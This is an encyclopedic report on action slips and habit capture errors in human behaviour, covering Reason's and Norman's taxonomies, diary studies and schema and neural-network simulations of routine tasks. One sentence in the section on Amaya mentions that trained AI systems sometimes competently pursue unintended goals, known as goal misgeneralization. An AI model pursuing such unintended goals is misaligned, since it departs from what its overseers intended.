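# Action slips and habit capture errors in human behavior

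## Slips, lapses, mistakes and habits

An action slip is an action that departs from what the person meant to do, although the intention was sound. A capture error is a slip in which a more practised routine replaces the intended action, as when someone who means to drive to a shop drives home instead. Psychologists study such errors to learn how people control familiar actions while thinking of something else, and safety engineers study them because the same kind of error can be fatal in a cockpit or on a railway.

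The standard example comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which describes very absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and finally get into bed. Dressing for dinner and going to bed both begin with taking off the day's clothes, and these people continued with the sequence they normally followed later in the evening. James had the story secondhand, but he added an incident of his own. Revisiting Paris after ten years, he was in the street where he had once gone to school when he became lost in thought. When he next noticed his surroundings, he was on the stairs of a house many streets away, where he had lived during his schooldays there.

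He explained a practised action as a chain of movements in which the sensation of finishing one movement sets off the next, so the will is needed only to start the chain. That would explain how someone can go on undressing while thinking about other things. It does less to explain why he ended up in bed on that one evening, when he must have dressed for dinner without trouble on many others.

### Three questions about an error

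In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the British psychologist James Reason sorts such cases by whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved what the person wanted. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and Reason does not count it as an error. If the person intended to act but the actions departed from that intention, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the aim, the plan was probably at fault, and the error is a mistake.

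Variations on the bedroom story illustrate a slip, a lapse and a mistake. The man who means to dress for dinner but gets into bed has made a slip. If he stops in the middle of the room and cannot remember why he came upstairs, he has had a lapse, because he has forgotten his intention and does not carry it out. If he puts on evening dress as he intended and then learns that the dinner is tomorrow, he has made a mistake, because he carried out his plan correctly but the plan was wrong.

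In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake. The classification doesn't depend on how much harm the error causes. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while operating the wrong control in a nuclear power plant may be catastrophic, but Reason argues that the difference lies mostly in the surroundings and hardly at all in the psychology.

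The term "error" also excludes failures caused by chance. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's working definition of an error as a planned sequence that misses its goal "without the intervention of some chance agency", so a driver who fails to reach the shop because a fallen tree blocks the road has not made an error.

The scheme is weakest at the border between slips and lapses. Reason divides an intended act into stages: forming the plan, storing the intention until the right moment, carrying it out, and checking progress. He places lapses at storage and slips at execution. But a failure at any stage can make a person leave out a step, so an observer who sees only the omission cannot tell which stage failed. *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), by the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman, instead treats forgetting an intention as a kind of slip, and his later book *The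 Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* lists memory lapses under both slips and mistakes. Reason's usage is more convenient for capture errors because it separates doing the wrong thing from forgetting to do something.

### What counts as a capture error

Norman defines a capture error as a familiar habit replacing the intended sequence of actions. He summarizes this as "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." He calls the bedroom story the classic example.

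In one of Norman's own examples, he wants to drive from his university to the fish store. The route is almost the same as his route home, so the plan is the usual drive plus one turn-off. If the intention to turn is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he drives on and ends up at home without the fish. His activation-trigger-schema theory, which he built to explain such cases, defines "active enough" more precisely. In another case he collected, someone who had recently been playing cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". The sequences for counting pages and cards are the same up to ten, and the error began where they first differ.

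Capture errors have several names. Reason calls them "strong habit intrusions", which Mylopoulos (2021) shortens to "habit intrusion" in *Oops! I Did it Again*, a philosophical paper on everyday slips. The paper also records another of Reason's terms, "double capture slip". *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, by Freed and Remington of NASA's Ames Research Center, uses "habit capture errors". This report uses the shorter term "capture error" for all of them.

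The definitions differ a little in emphasis. Norman stresses the similarity between two sequences of action, while Reason identifies the error by an intact, well-organised sequence that recognisably belongs to some other activity. Reason's definition therefore includes a person who wanders into the bathroom with no clear purpose and brushes their teeth, even though there was hardly any intended sequence for the routine to resemble.

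A capture error differs from a fumble in that the person performs the action fluently. Mylopoulos describes a novice gymnast who attempts a first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand. The gymnast has failed but has not slipped, because slips happen in actions that people already know how to do. Expert golfers with "the yips", a wrist spasm during a routine putt, do know how to putt. One influential theory holds that they attend too closely to the movement, whereas people who slip usually attend too little. The man in the bedroom goes through the actions of going to bed fluently, with no spasm or fumble.

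In a plain omission, no habitual routine replaces the intended action. Someone lost in thought at a crossing fails to notice the green light and does nothing instead of crossing. Someone who forgets to wash their hair in the shower likewise skips a step without doing anything else in its place. With a bad plan, the error is in the intention itself, as when a driver sets out for a shop that closed last month and arrives there as intended. A change of mind is not a slip either. In Mylopoulos's example, a person means to take out the garbage after dinner but decides to leave it until morning and settles on the couch with a book.

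In other slips, a person performs the right routine on the wrong object. One person in Norman's collection threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, presumably not out of habit. Norman attributes this slip to an underspecified intention, because the toilet and the basket are both containers of roughly the right shape.

These borders are useful but not sharp. Norman repeats two of Reason's cases: a man who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in", and a person who reached up to remove glasses they were not wearing. He classifies both as mode errors, actions that would be right in a different situation, but remarks that they could also be capture errors. He holds that most slips have several causes and that any way of sorting them depends on a theory. A count of capture errors therefore depends partly on how the person counting classifies slips. Nearly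 every capture error also contains an omission. The driver who arrives home by mistake has followed the home route and has also failed to turn off, and it is not obvious which explains the other.

### Two meanings of "habit"

Norman's definition relies on the word "habit", which has two easily confused meanings. *Habits*, an article in *Current Biology*, cites the Oxford Dictionary of English for both: a settled or regular practice, and an automatic reaction to a specific situation. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, describes a similar split between ordinary speakers and academics. Ordinary speakers identify habits by observable features, such as how often, persistently and automatically a person does something. Academics define habits by their cause, and many call a behaviour habitual only if a cue in the surroundings triggers it and no goal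 directs it.

In the academic sense, a habit is a learned response that a cue triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action, by contrast, is one that a person chooses because they expect a certain outcome and currently want it. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, describes the 1980s theory behind this distinction. Early in learning, a person or animal acts because it expects and wants the result. With repetition, a direct link between the stimulus and the response can come to drive the action, which then continues even when the result is no longer wanted. The usual laboratory test is outcome devaluation, in which researchers make the reward worthless after training and check whether the response continues.

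Someone who makes coffee every morning without thinking has a habit in the everyday sense. If a doctor forbids coffee and the person stops the next morning without difficulty, the same behaviour looks goal-directed by the laboratory definition. Watson and colleagues point out that health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and researchers on skill use speed as a sign of automaticity, but many such methods give no clear threshold at which a goal-directed action becomes a habit. The laboratory definition does give a threshold, but it is narrow and some way from real-life habits.

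It also has a logical difficulty. If a person stops responding once the reward is worthless, a goal was probably guiding the response, but carrying on does not show that no goal was involved. De Houwer points out that the reward may have kept some of its value, the study may have had too few observations to detect a change, or the person may have been pursuing another goal that the experimenter had not devalued. Psychologists disagree about how much this matters. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) draw on several fields of research and on direct tests for hidden goals to argue that habits are associations in memory between a context and a response and do not depend on goals. They oppose the view that habitual behaviour serves goals. De Houwer's argument does not refute theirs, but it means that persistence alone cannot prove their claim.

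The everyday meaning of "habit" is enough to describe capture errors. Norman's and Reason's definitions require only that a well-practised routine appears where the person intended something else. The man who went to bed at dinner time may not have shown a habit in the strict sense, which would mean acting without wanting the outcome. Undressing may have brought the whole bedtime plan back to mind, including its purpose, so that for a minute or two he did intend to go to bed. His behaviour would look the same in either case. Everyday capture errors are therefore poor evidence that people have habits of the laboratory kind. By the same reasoning, if experimenters have trouble producing such habits in volunteers, that is no reason to doubt that people make everyday capture errors, such as driving home without stopping to buy fish as they had intended.

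### What the evidence has to settle

Researchers differ in how they explain why a routine sometimes takes over from an intended action. Reason names three conditions that promote absent-minded errors: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention taken up by a worry or distraction, and a change in the plan or surroundings. Without the change, the routine would have been the right thing to do. Mylopoulos attributes the error mainly to a failure to keep attention on the current task, and less to a failure to suppress the competing routine. Freed and Remington attribute it to a failure of memory, in which the person does not retrieve the one fact that makes today different and acts on a default assumption. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same error.

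The other question is whether a person making a capture error is pursuing a wrong goal or failing to pursue the right one. In *Out of Habit*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya argues that a person who slips is still acting on the original intention, and that habit supplies the wrong way of carrying it out. Researchers ask a similar question about trained AI systems, some of which competently pursue an unintended goal in a new situation, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

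Amaya's main case is a police shooting in Oakland, California, on January 1, 2009. Officer Johannes Mehserle warned Oscar Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and killed him. Mehserle had practiced drawing the gun for many hours and the taser for a few at most. The prosecution argued that the killing was intentional, and Mehserle was convicted of manslaughter. Amaya follows the court record and grants that Mehserle's actual state of mind may have been somewhat different, but points to details that fit a taser better than a gun. Mehserle moved back to gain distance, which a taser needs, and he pulled the trigger once, although police train to fire a gun two or three times. On this reading, his intention to use the taser kept guiding his actions until he fired.

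The argument works well where the routine is an old or usual way to reach the present goal. Drawing the weapon on the right had been the trained way to subdue a suspect. In another of Amaya's examples, someone who drives to their former address after moving house is still trying to get home. The argument fits James's bedroom example less well, because getting into bed has never been a way of dressing for dinner. Either the man has temporarily taken up a different goal, or his movements are continuing without any goal.

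## What people record in diaries of everyday slips

Most known examples of capture errors come from people who wrote down their own slips soon after making them. Reason took up the subject after a slip in his kitchen in the early 1970s. In *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, Darby (2014) recounts that Reason was about to spoon tea into the pot when his cat began howling to be fed. He opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot. It struck Reason, then a psychology lecturer in need of a research topic, that the slip was not at all random. Both tasks were automatic routines in a familiar room, he was probably thinking about something else until the cat interrupted, and food can be spooned into a teapot just as it can into a cat's bowl.

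Reason later put slips that mix two active tasks, like the teapot slip, in a separate class called interference errors. The teapot slip was not quite a capture error because he never switched to feeding the cat. It gave him the idea that such slips follow rules, and he needed many more examples to find those rules.

### The collections

For a study published in 1979, Reason had 35 volunteers keep a diary of their slips for two weeks. They recorded 433, or about six per person per week. Norman quotes several of these reports. One person, on the way to get the car out of the garage, stopped in the back porch and put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. Another started to pour a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of tea they had just made. Reason and Mycielska followed with a book, *Absent-Minded?*, in 1982.

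Jónsdóttir and colleagues repeated the diary study in 2007 with 189 healthy volunteers for one week. The volunteers recorded 6.4 slips on average, almost the same rate as Reason's volunteers. The number varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so ten or eleven slips in the week was not unusual. The researchers were interested in patients who worry about their memory after a minor head injury or whiplash. Their complaints often sound like ordinary absent-mindedness, and a diary may reassure them by showing that they slip less often than they had thought.

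The number of slips did not rise with perceived stress, which is a little surprising because Reason lists worry among the causes of absent-minded errors. Carrigan and Barkus (2016), in *A systematic review of cognitive failures in daily life*, suggest that the measure may have been too narrow because it mainly reflects how much control people feel they have over their lives. Someone who feels in control can still be preoccupied when a slip occurs.

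Norman's collection was larger but came from more varied sources. He examined about 1,000 incidents, of which 200 were his own, and the rest included Reason's published examples, a book on pilot error, official accident reports and an older collection of errors by pilots. For his analysis he used slips recorded immediately by the person who made them or by an observer, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered. Because Norman used Reason's examples, their agreement about what capture errors look like is not independent confirmation. Jónsdóttir and colleagues collected new slips, but their main result concerns how many slips people make rather than what kind.

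### Where the 40 per cent comes from

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason estimates that strong habit intrusions make up about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. He cites no study or count to support the figure.

The 1979 study also contains a figure of 40 per cent, which is easy to mistake for the source of the estimate. That figure was the share of slips that were storage failures, in which people lost track of what they had already done or meant to do, as with the second kettle of water. The gardening boots were an example of a test failure, in which people did not check their progress at a point where two routines diverge. Test failures are much more like capture errors, and they made up about 20 per cent of the slips. In his later chapter, Reason still treats storage failures separately, as failures of memory such as leaving a letter on the hall table instead of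 posting it. He classes strong habit intrusions as failures of attention.

The 40 per cent figure is therefore best read as an experienced researcher's estimate. It also depends on how one counts errors, because nearly every capture error also contains an omission, which Reason considers the most frequent type of error.

Norman refused to give percentages for his collection because he thought they would mislead. Observers choose what to write down, it is sometimes hard to decide what counts as an error, and he had set out to gather examples of every form of slip, so he had not recorded every case. He thought researchers would probably have to film long stretches of ordinary behaviour and study the recordings in detail to learn how common each form is.

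### Strong but wrong

The collections are more useful for describing what capture errors have in common. The intruding routine runs intact, as Reason's definition requires. The person has performed it often and recently, and it shares places, movements or objects with what they meant to do. Putting on gardening boots in the porch has all of these features except perhaps recency, which the account does not mention. Recency is clearer in Norman's page-counting slip, which followed a spell of playing cards.

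Similarity and completeness are visible in the reports themselves, but frequency and recency rest on ratings, which need more caution. An observer recognises a habit intrusion partly by seeing that the actions belong to a familiar activity, so it is unsurprising that the activity turns out to be a frequent one. Most of what people do in their own kitchens is frequent and recent anyway. Reason made a stronger claim in 1979, that a sequence becomes more likely to intrude the more often and the more recently a person has performed it successfully. Testing this would require comparing the routines that intruded with similar routines that could have intruded but did not, and diaries contain only the routines that intruded.

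The distraction that Reason blames for absent-minded errors does its damage at points where the routine and the intended action diverge. Too much attention can also cause trouble. After an interruption, people may stop to ask themselves how far they have got in an automatic task. If they guess too early a point they repeat a step, and if they guess too late a point they leave one out. He adds four situations that make habit intrusions in particular more likely:

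- A new goal requires the person to leave an established routine. Norman's drive to the fish store is an example.
- Local conditions have changed, so the person must adjust a familiar routine. In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus."
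- The person enters a familiar place without much of an intention. Someone who strays into the bathroom may start brushing their teeth.
- Something in the present surroundings resembles a very familiar setting. One person approached the turnstile on the way out of a library and pulled out a wallet as if to pay.

The person at the turnstile added that they knew no money was required. This is some evidence against the view that people make capture errors because they fail to recall what is different about the present occasion. It isn't conclusive, since the person may have known it only in the sense that they could have said so if asked. The bus driver's statement fits that view much better, but he gave it at an inquest into six deaths, and he may not have reliably known what he was thinking as he approached the bridge.

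### How people notice

Diarists can write down only the slips they notice. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, used a diary collection of nearly 600 slips and mistakes to study how people discover them. Sometimes people detect the wrong action. One of Norman's informants stopped just before pouring tea into an open tomato can next to the cup. In other cases people detect the outcome, like the woman who poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and realised only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. Sellen's remaining group, limiting functions, covers errors that people discover because something stops them from continuing, such as trying the house key in the office door.

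Norman's account of monitoring suggests why people often detect capture errors late. To notice a slip, a person has to compare what they are doing with what they intended, and the two must be described at the same level. "Drive to the fish store" is an abstract intention, while turning the wheel is a physical movement. A driver who heads home by mistake still turns the wheel correctly at each point, so they would have to check the route, not just their movements, to notice the error.

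Norman describes a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but said "window" instead. The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request through several frustrating exchanges. Norman thinks the driver was checking whether "window" had come out clearly, which it had, and not whether it was the right word.

### What the diaries miss

Reason believes that many errors go unnoticed by both the person who makes them and anyone nearby. Norman observes that when someone completely forgets an intention, there is little to alert either the person or an onlooker. A capture error, however, often leaves evidence, as when a driver who meant to buy fish arrives home without any. Diaries therefore probably overstate capture errors relative to unnoticed omissions. There may be a smaller bias in the other direction, because people can catch the first movement of a wrong routine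 so early that they hardly notice it. MacKay argued that natural collections can still yield fair estimates if the missing cases are random with respect to the question, but they are unlikely to be random for a comparison of capture errors with omissions.

Keeping a diary might also change how much people report. In a 2014 conference poster, *How long should a diary be kept?*, Laughland and Kvavilashvili described a test of this with 34 volunteers whose average age was 68. Half recorded memory errors for 7 days and half for 28. In the first week, the 7-day group recorded about 8.2 errors each and the 28-day group about 6.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting also did not fall significantly over the four weeks. The researchers concluded that longer diaries are possible and even advisable. But the study could easily have missed a real effect because each group had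 only 17 people, and a gap of two errors a week would matter when estimating a rate.

The mix of errors also differed in the longer diaries. The 7-day group recorded similar numbers of absent-minded errors, forgotten intentions and failures to recall something they knew. Over 28 days, people recorded an average of 9.7 failures of recall but only 4.5 absent-minded errors. The proportions in a one-week diary may therefore not hold over a month. The volunteers said they had written down more than 90 per cent of their errors, but they could count only the errors they had noticed.

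Keeping a diary may also make people more careful. In *Everyday memory failures across adulthood*, a week-long diary study, all but six participants said that recording their failures either reduced the number or made no difference. If those impressions are right, diary counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

*Why do we forget?*, a 2026 study of forgotten intentions, notes that diarists record only what they experience as forgetting. This usefully excludes changes of plan, but it relies on people explaining their own behaviour correctly. Mazar and Wood, in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, give some reason to doubt that they do. They studied everyday coffee drinking in 112 American students and helping behaviour in 809 adults online. The strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet people mostly explained their behaviour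 by their inner states. A driver who meant to shop but went straight home out of habit might likewise decide that they were too tired, and so not record a slip.

Self-reports still have some value. Carrigan and Barkus reviewed 45 articles on everyday cognitive failures, most of them based on questionnaires, and found that people's reports agree to some extent with their spouses' ratings. People who report more failures also have more at-fault traffic accidents. The reports do not consistently match performance on laboratory tests of attention and memory, which Carrigan and Barkus take to mean that the two measure different things.

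### Slips per opportunity

Even a complete diary would show only how many slips a person made. Calculating the risk of a slip from a figure like 6.4 a week also requires knowing how many opportunities the person had to slip. The same information is missing from airline incident reports and from Reason's observation that slips cluster in kitchens, bathrooms and offices. Kitchens may provoke errors, or people may just do many routine things there.

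In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) estimated how common routine actions are. They prompted 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. Participants rated whether habit had started the action, whether they were carrying it out habitually, and whether they intended it. By their ratings, habit had started 65 per cent of all the actions, 88 per cent were being carried out habitually, and 76 per cent matched their intentions. The 88 per cent figure is the most relevant to capture errors that happen while an action is being carried out. For example, a driver may deliberately set off for the fish store but drive out of habit, and the usual route can take over along the way.

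According to the University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46 per cent of the actions were started by habit and matched what the person intended. About 19 per cent were started by habit but did not match an intention. Many of these were presumably things that people do without having planned anything else, or bad habits they would like to drop. They cannot all be capture errors, which require a different intention at that moment, because the diarists would then have recorded far more than one slip a day. The figures are self-reported, and Mazar and Wood's results suggest that people may underestimate the part habit plays.

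Rebar and colleagues measured shares of sampled moments and did not count separate actions, so dividing the diary figure by theirs would not give an error rate. For capture errors, even the total number of habitual actions would be too broad a denominator. Suppose a commuter drives home 200 times in a year, means to stop at a shop on 10 of those drives, and forgets twice. The commuter has slipped on 1 per cent of all drives home but on 20 per cent of the drives where the plan departed from the routine. The higher figure measures the risk of relying on memory to make the change, and calculating it requires a record of the eight successful stops as well as the two failures.

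## Schema theories of how a routine takes over

A commuter who forgets to stop at the shop on two drives in ten remembers on the other eight, although the car, road and habit are the same. A theory of capture errors has to explain both outcomes. The best-known attempt is the activation-trigger-schema theory, which Norman published in 1981 with his collection of slips. In this theory, a familiar action is produced by many schemas, which are stored units of knowledge that can each run part of an action. Whether the person does the right thing depends on how active each schema is when it is needed.

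### How a schema takes control

Schemas form a loose hierarchy. The highest one, the parent schema, corresponds to the intention, such as driving home. It activates child schemas for parts of the task, such as braking, keeping to a speed and following the route, and each child can be the parent of smaller schemas. In a well-practised action, the person has to specify only the parent schema. The lower-level schemas then complete the action largely by themselves, except at a few critical choice points, so the driver can talk to a passenger.

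The intention to go home activates the schemas for all parts of the drive at once, so activation cannot determine when each one takes control. Norman therefore gives each schema a set of trigger conditions. The braking schema may be ready throughout the drive, but it takes control of the foot only when something ahead calls for braking. The more active a schema is, the less closely the situation has to match its conditions. Norman argues that if schemas required an exact match, many of the slips in his collection could not have happened.

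He traces slips to three sources: forming the intention, activating the schemas and triggering them. An intention can be faulty because the person has misread the situation, which produces mode errors, or because it is too vague, as with the dirty shirt that went into the toilet. Activation is faulty when a schema from outside the task becomes active, or when a schema that the task needs fades too soon. Triggering is faulty when an active schema takes control at the wrong moment or not at all. In one example from the collection, a runner was counting steps while preparing to greet a woman ahead, and answered "Thirty-three" when she said "Good morning" first.

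Norman classifies capture errors as a form of faulty activation. If a habit is strong enough, a partial match with the surroundings can activate its parent schema, which may then be triggered. He distinguishes these errors from slips in which something in view prompts the wrong action even though the two routines are not similar. In one such slip, a man standing outside a visitor's room meant to telephone the department secretary with the room number, but dialled the room number instead of the secretary's.

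### The drive to the fish store

When Norman sets out for the fish store, he already has a schema for the usual drive home. He needs a new schema for the turn-off, and it has to stay active until he reaches the junction.

Norman gives no numbers and no formula for combining activation with match, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose that a schema's strength at the junction is its activation plus its match to the scene, and that the stronger schema takes control. The home-route schema has a steady activation of 0.50. The detour schema starts at 0.90 but loses a tenth of its remaining activation every minute. Both schemas match the junction equally well, at 0.40.

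| Minutes to reach the junction | Strength of detour schema | Strength of home-route schema | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 + 0.40 = 1.06 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Turns off for the fish store |
| 5 | 0.53 + 0.40 = 0.93 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Turns off for the fish store |
| 6 | 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Drives home |
| 10 | 0.31 + 0.40 = 0.71 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Drives home |

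With these figures, one extra minute in traffic is enough to turn a successful errand into a capture error. Thinking about dinner on the way would restore some of the detour schema's activation. A large sign for the fish store at the junction would instead improve the detour's match. If the match rose to 0.60, the detour would still win after ten minutes, by 0.91 to 0.90.

In this example, the home-route schema was supposed to be active, and it took control because the detour schema had faded. This fits a little awkwardly into Norman's classification, which lists capture errors under unintended activation and fading schemas under a separate heading. The gardening boots example fits unintended activation better, since fetching the car gave the gardening schema no reason to be active. The theory therefore allows a capture error to begin either when an unintended schema becomes active or when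 the intended one fades. In principle one could tell which happened first in a given case, but nobody can measure the activation of a schema in a driver's head.

### Competition and attention

In *Attention to Action* (1980), Norman and the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice added an account of how schemas compete, a process they call contention scheduling. Schemas that need the same limbs or mental resources inhibit one another, so a small lead in activation tends to grow until one schema passes its threshold and takes control. The threshold may fall as a person uses the schema more, which would be one way that practice makes a routine easier to trigger.

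Once a schema has taken control, it keeps running until it reaches its goal, something blocks it, or the person actively stops it, even if its activation has dropped. This would explain why intruding routines so often run from start to finish. For example, a man who has started going to bed by mistake would need no further trigger to finish.

Norman and Shallice put a supervisory attentional mechanism above this competition. It can raise or lower the activation of schemas, but it cannot choose between them directly. People need it for planning, for dealing with unexpected problems, for new or dangerous actions, and for overcoming a strong habit. When attention moves elsewhere, the intended schema loses the extra activation. If it shares many features with a schema that the person uses more often, the more frequent one is then likely to win. James's account of the bedroom story does not explain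 why the man slipped on that evening and not on most others. According to this theory, he usually thought about dinner enough to keep the right schema ahead, but that evening he did not.

The same reasoning applies to actions a person has decided not to take. One of the two researchers had decided not to finish a very rich dessert. Resisting it meant continuously inhibiting the eating schema, and after a brief lapse of attention "the cake got eaten".

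Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people respond to a signal while making a movement. They respond more slowly if the signal arrives at the start or end of the movement than in the middle, as one would expect if attention mattered most when one schema has to replace another. Norman and Shallice also discuss patients with frontal lobe damage. In a card-sorting test, these patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even when the examiner tells them it is wrong, yet they are also unusually distractible. The theory attributes both of these seemingly opposite symptoms to a loss of supervision. If one schema is much more active than the others, the patient keeps following it, and if several are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings determine which one takes over.

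A weakness of the theory is that it can fit almost any explanation of a particular slip. Norman and Shallice suggest that the man in the gardening boots may have wished to avoid going to work, and that James's diner may not have wanted the dinner. In their account, neither the wish nor the familiar cue would have been enough alone, but together they could have caused the slip. That may be true, but after any slip one can suppose a lapse of attention, a cue or a hidden wish strong enough to explain it, and a theory stated only in words does not limit how strong any of these could be.

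### When the intention leaves something out

Reason's underspecification principle focuses on the intention rather than on competition between schemas. According to the principle, when an intention, a memory or a perception does not fully specify what to do, people tend to respond in a way that is frequent and familiar in that setting. The person who strays into the bathroom and starts brushing their teeth is a nearly pure example.

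*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of a children's game. The questioner asks a series of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, then asks what you call the white of an egg. Most people answer "yolk", partly because it rhymes with the earlier answers and partly because it is strongly associated with eggs, while "albumin" is a rare word. Perception can fail in a similar way. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green where they usually meet a green one, and Reason suggests that in familiar tasks people accept a crude match to what they expect.

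This principle fits with Norman's theory. A fading detour schema is one way an intention can become incomplete, and the home route is the familiar response that completes it. Reason's principle is broader, since it also covers words and signals, but it is less definite because it gives no way to judge how complete an intention was before the error. It also explains little about slips that depend on similarity, such as the shirt in the toilet. Reason lists similarity as a separate influence from strong habit, so in some cases the two could favor different errors.

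### A simulation with schemas and goals

For twenty years contention scheduling was only described in words, and nobody could be sure it would produce orderly behaviour. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned it into a computer program that simulates making a cup of instant coffee. The program has 22 schemas, two simulated hands and a simulated breakfast tray with 13 objects.

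Each schema has an activation between 0 and 1. On every cycle the program updates this value from five influences: the parent schema, the objects on the tray, the schema's own current activation, its competitors and a little random noise. A schema takes control when its activation passes 0.6. Goals are separate from schemas. Sweetened coffee is a goal, and the program has one schema for reaching it with the sugar bowl and another for using a packet. These two compete, and when either is finished the program marks the goal as achieved and moves on. With suitable settings, the program makes coffee without errors. In the run that Cooper and Shallice published, it takes 12 actions and 397 cycles.

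The program produces capture errors when the balance between these influences is wrong. If objects have too much influence compared with parent schemas, the sight of an object is enough to set off an action, and the program picks things up and puts them down without using them. If schemas reinforce their own activation too strongly, a larger routine can win at the wrong time. In one run, the program picked up the sugar bowl and drank from it before making the coffee.

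Drinking from the sugar bowl is an odd capture error. Drinking is a familiar action, but nobody habitually does it from a sugar bowl, and diarists rarely report anything so strange. The model also leaves out practice. Cooper and Shallice built the schemas by hand and gave them all the same threshold, although Norman and Shallice had suggested that thresholds fall with use. The simulation therefore shows how a wrong schema can take control, but not why that schema is so often the more practised one.

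Cooper and Shallice were at least as interested in patients with action disorganisation syndrome, who make many errors in everyday tasks after brain damage. They varied the influence of parent schemas relative to objects from 0 to 1 and ran the program 50 times at each setting. Between about 0.75 and 0.95, the program made coffee without errors, while between 0.60 and 0.75 it behaved rather like the patients. Below 0.35, it mostly toyed with objects.

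The damaged program did not match the patients in every respect. One patient, known as HH, often used the wrong object and put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times, but the program almost never made that kind of error. Cooper and Shallice suggest that HH may have had a second impairment, or that the rest of his breakfast interfered with making the coffee. The program also never returned to a completed part of the task after doing something else, as some patients do, because any goal it had reached stayed marked as complete.

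### A simulation without them

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, doubt that people need a hierarchy of schemas. They imagine a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A single schema for adding sugar cannot represent the differences between the customers, while three separate schemas would not capture that the waiter is doing nearly the same thing each time. Botvinick and Plaut also object that Cooper and Shallice had to build the hierarchy into the program and did not explain how a person would learn it.

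Their alternative is a recurrent neural network, a set of simple units whose connections carry information from one step to the next. At each step, the input describes the object in view and the object in hand, and the output selects an action such as pouring or looking at the spoon. Between the input and output are 50 hidden units. Each unit's activation is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum of the activations reaching it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The hidden units also receive their own previous activations, so their current pattern carries traces of earlier steps. No unit represents adding sugar, making coffee or any goal.

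Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of coffee making and two of tea making, along with 267 single steps showing what one could do with the objects. After each sequence, a learning procedure adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct actions. After 20,000 passes through the training set, the network made coffee or tea correctly in all 300 test runs. It also learned the waiter's three versions when trained on them.

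Random noise was added to the network's hidden units to imitate distraction. With a little noise, most errors were complete parts of a task performed in the wrong place, and they tended to occur where one part ended and another began. The most common error in tea making was adding cream, which belonged only to the coffee task. Both drinks included the same steps for adding sugar, so at the end of those steps the object in view did not show which drink the network was making. Only a slight difference in the pattern of hidden-unit activity distinguished the two tasks. If noise pushed the tea pattern close enough to the coffee pattern, the network's next action was to look at the cream carton.

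Adding cream to tea resembles a capture error much more closely than drinking from the sugar bowl does, and it becomes more likely with practice at making coffee, as a capture error should. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with different proportions of the two tasks and tested it with the same amount of noise. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. The network had no built-in rule that made frequent routines intrude. With more coffee making in its training, a smaller disturbance was enough to push it from tea making into coffee making.

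The network fits patients less well in some respects. With heavier noise, meant to represent brain damage, it left out many steps. At one noise level, 77 per cent of its errors were omissions, compared with about 30 to 40 per cent among patients in several studies. Unlike the hierarchical program, however, it reproduced the finding that omissions make up a larger share of errors as patients become more impaired.

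### The argument between the modellers

Botvinick and Plaut had treated schemas and goals as descriptions that an observer applies to their network's behaviour. Cooper and Shallice (2006) responded in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, using further arguments and simulations to defend the view that schemas and goals cause behaviour. In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) called this critique careful and constructive, but said it had mistaken superficial details of their model's implementation for basic points of theory.

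Other researchers found gaps in the network account. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects that the network model's training regime is implausible and that the model cannot explain how human behaviour is directed at goals. The thesis *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted a routine quite readily when circumstances changed, and their choice of action depended on more than how often the steps had occurred together. These results are a problem for a model that learns only from the sequences it is trained on. An explicit goal of sweetened coffee would give a model at least a starting point for explaining why a person who finds the sugar bowl empty looks for another source of sugar.

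The network better explains why practice matters, while the program better explains flexibility. These advantages don't show how people carry out routines, because a network could probably learn something that works like a goal if its training required one, and a hierarchical model could learn its thresholds from experience.

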